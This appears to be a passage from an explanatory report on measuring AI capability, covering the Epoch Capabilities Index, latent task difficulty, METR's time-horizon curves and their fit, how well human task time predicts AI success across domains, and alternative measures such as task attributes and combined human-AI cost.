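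Ho and colleagues offered a translation for an earlier version of the index, on which GPT-5 scored about 2.65:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's measurement of two hours and 17 minutes. But the hours come from METR's software tasks, so the translation doesn't show a model's horizon in law or medicine.

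Because the index uses average scores, it also can't rate individual tasks, and its weighting is somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect count it twice. The choice of benchmarks can also change which model comes first. At the time of Liu and colleagues' study, the index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead.

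### Is the method circular?

Epoch AI explains that its method rates models as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. These two ratings depend on each other, so the method estimates them together, and the resulting model can still fail to fit the data. The table of three agents and three tasks has nine success rates, but the Rasch model has only five free numbers with which to reproduce them (three abilities and three difficulties, less one for the arbitrary zero), so most sets of nine percentages would not fit.

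Kordi and colleagues also checked their difficulty estimates on Qwen3 models, which they had not used to make the estimates. They sorted the questions in each dataset into ten groups by estimated difficulty, and the models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

However, Qwen3 models are much like the language models in the original data, and adding a new kind of agent can change which tasks look harder. Suppose plain language models solve a long multiplication 10% of the time and a riddle 80% of the time, while agents that can run code solve them 99% and 80% of the time. If half the pool can run code, the average success rate is 54.5% on the multiplication and 80% on the riddle, so the multiplication looks harder. If nine-tenths of the pool can run code, the rate on the multiplication rises to 90.1% and the riddle looks harder, even though neither task has changed.

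Developers can cause similar shifts by changing what they train for. Epoch AI considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. A single underlying ability may drive them all, or developers may be working on many unrelated skills at once. If the second explanation is right, the order of difficulty could change when a developer focuses on a different mix of skills.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates, because benchmark designers look for tasks that separate the current models. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capabilities grew almost twice as fast after about April 2024. Lewis suggests that some of this acceleration may come from the many reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks that appeared around then, whose slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. Even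 if the suggestion is right, the ranking of models would be more reliable than the distances between them.

An evaluator can test how much the choice of agents affects the difficulty estimates by leaving out one kind of agent at a time, such as all those that can run code, and refitting the model. Tasks that keep their place in the difficulty ranking have a similar difficulty across the different kinds of agent. For tasks that move a long way in the ranking, she should publish a separate difficulty for each kind.

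## Converting human time into difficulty for AI systems

Latent difficulty has units that mean nothing outside the statistical model, so METR measures an AI system's ability in human time instead. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the best models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. To turn this pattern into a time horizon, METR needs a curve that gives the success rate at every task length in between.

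### METR's success curve

METR assumes that the logit of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

logit of success = slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time).

When a task's human time equals the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the success rate is 50%. Each doubling of human time lowers the logit by the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite. At that slope, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

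For each AI system, METR finds the horizon and slope that make its observed results most likely. The tasks come in families of up to 20 similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The fitted curve also gives horizons at other success rates. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, or a logit of ln 4 = 1.386. With a slope of 0.6, reaching that logit takes 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 halvings of human time, so the 80% horizon should be 137/2^2.31, or about 28 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's reported figure as 25 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.56.

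The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested another curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life equal to the horizon:

success rate = 2^(−human time / horizon).

METR explains that this curve would result if longer tasks had proportionally more steps and the agent had to get every step right. The million-move Tower of Hanoi was a task of this kind, since the model's error rate per move stayed about the same regardless of the number of discs. On this curve, GPT-5 would have about a 0.5% chance of failure per minute and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The table compares the two curves.

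| Human time | METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 34 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 35% | 25% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 23% | 6% |

The reported 25 minutes is much closer to METR's curve, but it isn't independent evidence, because METR got it by fitting that same kind of curve. It is still some evidence, because the fit could have produced any slope. A slope of 0.85 would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but the slope fitted to GPT-5's results was much flatter.

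### Variation among tasks of the same length

The curve is probably flatter because tasks that take humans the same time differ in how hard they are for the AI. Suppose the chance of failure per minute is constant on any one task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 35 minutes and the other half 22 hours. The average success rate is then 80% on 25-minute tasks and 50% on 137-minute tasks, which matches both of GPT-5's reported horizons. At 137 minutes, the agent would succeed 93% of the time on tasks with the longer half-life and 7% of the time on tasks with the shorter one.

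GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours were similarly divided. It always solved about a third of them and never solved another third. METR's curve predicts success rates between 44% and 59% for tasks of that length. If every task had a success rate in that range, six runs at the same task would all succeed or all fail less than 5% of the time. METR normally makes six runs or more per task, so chance can't explain such uniform results on about two-thirds of the tasks.

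GPT-5's horizon therefore mostly reflected how many two-hour tasks it could do, and only partly how reliable it was on each one. If such a model fails a two-hour task, it will often fail again on a retry, whereas a model with an even chance on every task would probably succeed within two or three attempts.

Besides variation between tasks, another possible explanation is that agents make most of their fatal mistakes early on, for example by misreading the instructions. An agent that got through the first ten minutes of a task would then be fairly unlikely to fail later, so success rates would fall more slowly. But early mistakes alone wouldn't explain why repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome so often.

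### How much the shape of the curve matters

The choice of curve has the largest effect on systems that can do nearly all of the tasks. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at 12 hours. In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry changed all of its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its horizon fell to nine hours even though its results were now strictly better.

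This happens because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A single failure on one of them is so improbable that fitting it flattens the whole curve, which then drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A small change to METR's method, using a single slope for all AI systems, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Barry thinks the limited number of tasks is a bigger problem than the choice of curve, since it often makes the horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Errors in the human times add to this uncertainty, although ErnestScribbler found that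 they hardly affect the doubling time.

Horizons at higher success rates depend even more on the choice of curve. For GPT-5, a slope of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 40 seconds, while a constant chance of failure gives two minutes. The difference matters to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

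### A curve from human time to latent difficulty

A straight line also implies that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can rise steeply or stay flat but can never fall. The same curve, f, applies to every system:

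logit of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ human time).

In a fuller version, each task has its own latent difficulty. The curve gives the average difficulty for tasks of a given human time, and individual tasks vary around it. Tasks from the same family can be all harder or all easier than the average for their human times.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. An AI system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

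Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. One possible cause is the time people spend reading instructions and submitting answers, which makes up much of a short task's rating but has little to do with the work itself. The flat stretch may also just reflect which tasks METR happened to include at those lengths.

To test whether the curve could predict results it had not been fitted to, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions of their model predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used, and much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the new method changes estimates of earlier AI progress more than estimates of recent horizons.

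Nguyen and Fithian also looked at how often repeated runs agree. If runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right success rate, an AI system should pass all of its runs or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks. This happened in 83% of cases. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, but they found that they also had to account for some systems doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks. For instance, a system may know an obscure software library that one task depends on, and so pass every time while an equally able system always fails. An evaluator who can do more runs will therefore usually learn more by adding tasks than by repeating existing ones.

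Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of each system's ability to fit METR's chart, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. Their own time horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's numbers are therefore a good measure of relative ability on its tasks, even where they are less accurate about how long a task a system can complete.

#### Predictiveness and comparability

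Nguyen and Fithian suggest questions for anyone who wants to express AI ability in human time, including these two:

- **Predictiveness:** are tasks with longer human times harder for AI systems? If success rates are nearly the same on short and long tasks, a longer horizon doesn't show much improvement.
- **Comparability:** does the same ratio between human times mean the same increase in difficulty across the whole range? If not, a doubling from one hour to two can't be equated with a doubling from five minutes to ten.

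METR's software tasks do well on predictiveness overall but fail on comparability between 2 and 30 minutes. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the relationship stays linear beyond that.

These two questions are worth asking only if the tasks represent the work the evaluator cares about, a single difficulty and a single ability describe the results well enough, and human time means the same thing for every task. Nguyen and Fithian assume all three in their analysis. Outside software, the evidence often casts doubt on these assumptions too.

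### Human time in other domains

In 2025 METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming, computer use and other areas. It treated human time as too weak a predictor if the slope was below 0.25 for most models, meaning that doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Human time predicted success especially well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the slope was much steeper than 0.6. METR suspects that the hard problems there not only take longer but are also harder in other ways. If so, human time predicts success well partly because it rises with other sources of difficulty. The slope was also consistent across models of different ability on mock AIME papers, although METR estimated those human times from how long contestants should allow for each question.

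On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, human time seemed to predict the results of GPT-4 Turbo but not those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that gets nearly everything right leaves few failures to compare with human time, and those may come from wrong answer keys or gaps in its knowledge. METR also had few questions, and they covered a narrow range of human times.

#### Video length and human time

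Video length was a poor predictor of success on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this slope of roughly 0.14 would put the model's 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test.

METR considered whether long videos contained a lot of irrelevant footage. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the length of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero. METR thinks this is because a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer.

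These results are weaker evidence against human time than they seem, because METR used the length of the video instead of timing anyone. A person with a video player can skip to the right scene and may answer a question about an hour-long film in two minutes. METR found no readily available human times for these benchmarks, so measured times might still predict AI success quite well. The prices of freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer also predicted AI success poorly, but they aren't human times either.

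#### Labour-market tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, poses a more direct challenge. In the study, workers evaluated AI on thousands of labour-market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite it as finding that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work.

AI might take over tasks in a crashing wave or a rising tide. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes a crashing wave as AI going from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. In a rising tide, AI improves more gradually across all tasks.

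The slope largely determines which of these happens. Moving from a 10% to a 90% success rate raises the logit by 4.4. With a slope of 0.6, that takes 7.3 doublings of the time horizon, or just over four years at seven months per doubling. With a slope of 0.1, it takes 44 doublings, or about 26 years. In the second case, a worker whose job consists of two-hour tasks would see AI get slightly better at all of them each year and would have much longer to adapt. This calculation assumes the same doubling time in both cases, which may not be true.

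#### Differences in the level of the horizon

Even where human time predicts success within a domain, tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI across domains. METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions in 2025, while horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. OSWorld 2.0 has since confirmed that some tasks that are quick for people are hard for agents. Horizons also grew at different rates, doubling about every three months on the mock AIME papers and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

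Some of these horizons are rough, because many benchmarks publish only an overall score. METR can't estimate both a horizon and a slope from a single score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 in those cases. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark where every task takes a person an hour, its horizon is nearly 13 hours with a slope of 0.6, about three and a half hours with a slope of 1.2, and 442 hours with a slope of 0.25. METR encourages researchers to publish results for individual tasks, from which the slope can be estimated.

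### Messy tasks and real work

Nearly all of these tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Each has complete instructions and a clear standard for success, while a real project may depend on other people, missing information or a goal that changes halfway through. METR found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original suite. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model scored above 30% on the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is of little use for judging current systems, but it shows that messiness mattered in addition to length. METR also found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

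*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with what METR-style horizons would predict for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam's other ratios imply that the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

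Naam's predicted horizons are reconstructed from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, so an error in that conversion would affect both ratios. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss as a statistical detail, and some of it probably comes from using an 80% success rate. *Research acceleration* (2026), the OpenAI report that Naam draws on, estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Together with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, that implies a slope of about 0.4. The agents would then look far more capable at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

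We would expect a flatter slope if real requests of the same length vary more in difficulty than benchmark tasks do. Some requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of all requests were impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, no AI system could succeed on more than 80% of requests of any length. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, so its horizons don't have this ceiling. An 80% horizon on real work therefore depends on the quality of the requests as well as the ability of the AI.

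Current models fall short on some ordinary work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on tasks its staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### METR's November 2026 results

By November 2026 METR was measuring longer tasks and tasks that need more judgement. In the update by Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months.

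The models did less well on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument probably takes a person minutes or hours, so human time is unlikely to explain why models that can complete very long software tasks have trouble scoring arguments.

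Training offers a better explanation. Developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, wherever a program can check the answer. This has made models much better at coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. Two software tasks and a judgement task could each take a person five hours, even if AI systems had been trained intensively on similar software tasks and hardly at all on similar judgement tasks.

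Human grading makes these comparisons less certain, since two experts may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful. The models would also look weak if only the best specialists could reach the pass mark. The results on philosophical arguments are more informative on this point, because people attempted the same task and did better than the models.

The faster doubling time may not be comparable with the earlier one, because many of the new tasks are much longer than those in the original suite and METR had to estimate their human times. If difficulty for AI rises slowly with human time among the new tasks, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes in the old suite, horizons will lengthen quickly without a correspondingly large improvement in ability. If it rises more steeply, a 3.6-month doubling time would understate the improvement. Plotting the latent difficulty of the new tasks against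 their human times would help show which is true.

### Scholl's objection to a common unit

Adam Scholl objects that time horizons put different kinds of difficulty on one scale, which is a problem however well the curve fits. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen's expedition through the Northwest Passage took three. Measured by time, Shannon's achievement was somewhat harder. But Shannon needed mathematical ideas that nobody had had before, while Amundsen needed seamanship, dogs and the patience to sit through Arctic winters. The two-year difference doesn't mean that someone capable of Shannon's work could also manage Amundsen's.

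One reply is that a quantity can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't measure any single underlying thing. A child's shoe size predicts the size of their vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, human time may predict AI success because longer tasks tend to have more steps, require more knowledge and offer more chances to go wrong.

On METR's own tasks, human time predicts AI success well, and the predictions hold up on task families left out of the fit. An evaluator can therefore use the time horizon to estimate how a new model will do on software tasks that take people up to a day, without deciding what difficulty is.

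But shoe size doesn't predict vocabulary among adults, because their feet have stopped growing, and nobody could have learned this from data on children alone. Likewise, we can't tell from the pattern in software tasks whether human time will predict AI success on projects that take years, or on work that depends mainly on judgement.

This matters because people extrapolate time horizons. Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. Five years of work at 2,000 hours a year is 10,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in less than three years. If the trend continued that far, AI could complete half of the five-year tasks that resemble those in METR's suite. Scholl is right that we can't tell from the number of hours whether it could also produce the next information theory.

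AI has already produced mathematics that experts thought might take decades, so there is little reason to assume that work like Shannon's is out of reach. But when Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, they had a precise statement to prove and a program that could check the result, and Shannon's work had neither. Time horizons don't distinguish between these two kinds of problem.

### Using several task attributes

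If human time combines several sources of difficulty, evaluators could try to measure them separately. For example, they could rate each task for how messy it is and how much judgement it needs, and add these to the formula:

logit of success = ability − a × log₂ human time − b × messiness − c × judgement.

Suppose each point on a messiness scale lowers the logit of an AI system's chance of success by 0.5. A system with a 50% chance of success on a clean task would have a 27% chance on a task that takes a person equally long but has two points of messiness. Without the messiness term, this difference would appear as unexplained variation among tasks of the same length.

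Zhou and colleagues have taken this furthest, rating each question on 18 scales for demands such as knowledge and reasoning. They found that these ratings predicted models' results on individual questions better than methods that learned directly from the text, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. Other researchers have had more modest success predicting the difficulty of coding tasks from graded features, as described earlier.

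Describing tasks by several attributes would also address part of Scholl's objection, since Shannon's and Amundsen's projects would have very different profiles. The drawback is that this requires a lot of data. If the messiest tasks in a suite are also the longest, the results can't show whether messiness or length made agents fail. The evaluator also needs short messy tasks and long clean ones, and with only 228 tasks, some combinations may be rare. She also loses the single number that made time horizons popular, although she could still publish a horizon for each kind of task, such as clean software work.

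Adding attributes is worthwhile only if it improves predictions for tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian note that when human time fails to predict difficulty, the right predictor may be missing, or the difficulties may be hard to predict from anything. The high agreement between repeated runs suggests that difficulty has causes not yet identified, because an AI system that fails the same task every time is not failing by chance. Some of these causes may be peculiar to that system and task, and no general list of attributes would capture them.

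### Using the combined cost of people and AI

Another proposal is to measure a task by the lowest cost at which people and AI can complete it together. This suits the many cases in which AI does part of the work and a person checks or finishes it. If someone gives a task to an AI first and does it herself when the AI fails, the expected cost is

AI cost + checking cost + chance of failure × cost of doing it by hand.

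Two tasks can take a person the same time and have the same AI success rate, yet the AI may be useful for only one of them. For example, an AI might cost $5 per attempt and succeed half the time on two tasks that would each cost $120 in a person's time. If checking the AI's work on the first task costs $20, the expected total is 5 + 20 + (0.5 × 120) = $85, so using the AI saves money. If checking its work on the second costs $90, the expected total is $155, and the person would do better to work alone.

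This is more informative than a time horizon for a company deciding what to delegate. METR similarly suggests that speed or productivity gains may matter more in domains where tasks that take people longer aren't harder for AI. Cost can also reflect partial success, since a half-finished program may save a programmer an hour even though a benchmark would count it as a failure.

The combined cost of human and AI work has serious disadvantages as a measure of difficulty. It changes whenever wages or AI prices do, so a task's measured difficulty could fall because a company cut its prices. Evaluators could fix the prices for comparisons over time, but they would still have to measure how long people take to check and repair AI work, which depends on how familiar they are with it. The measure is also a poor guide to some risks. Someone assessing whether an AI system could break into a network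 by itself needs to know whether it can complete the whole task, and a low combined cost could just mean that it works well with a skilled hacker.
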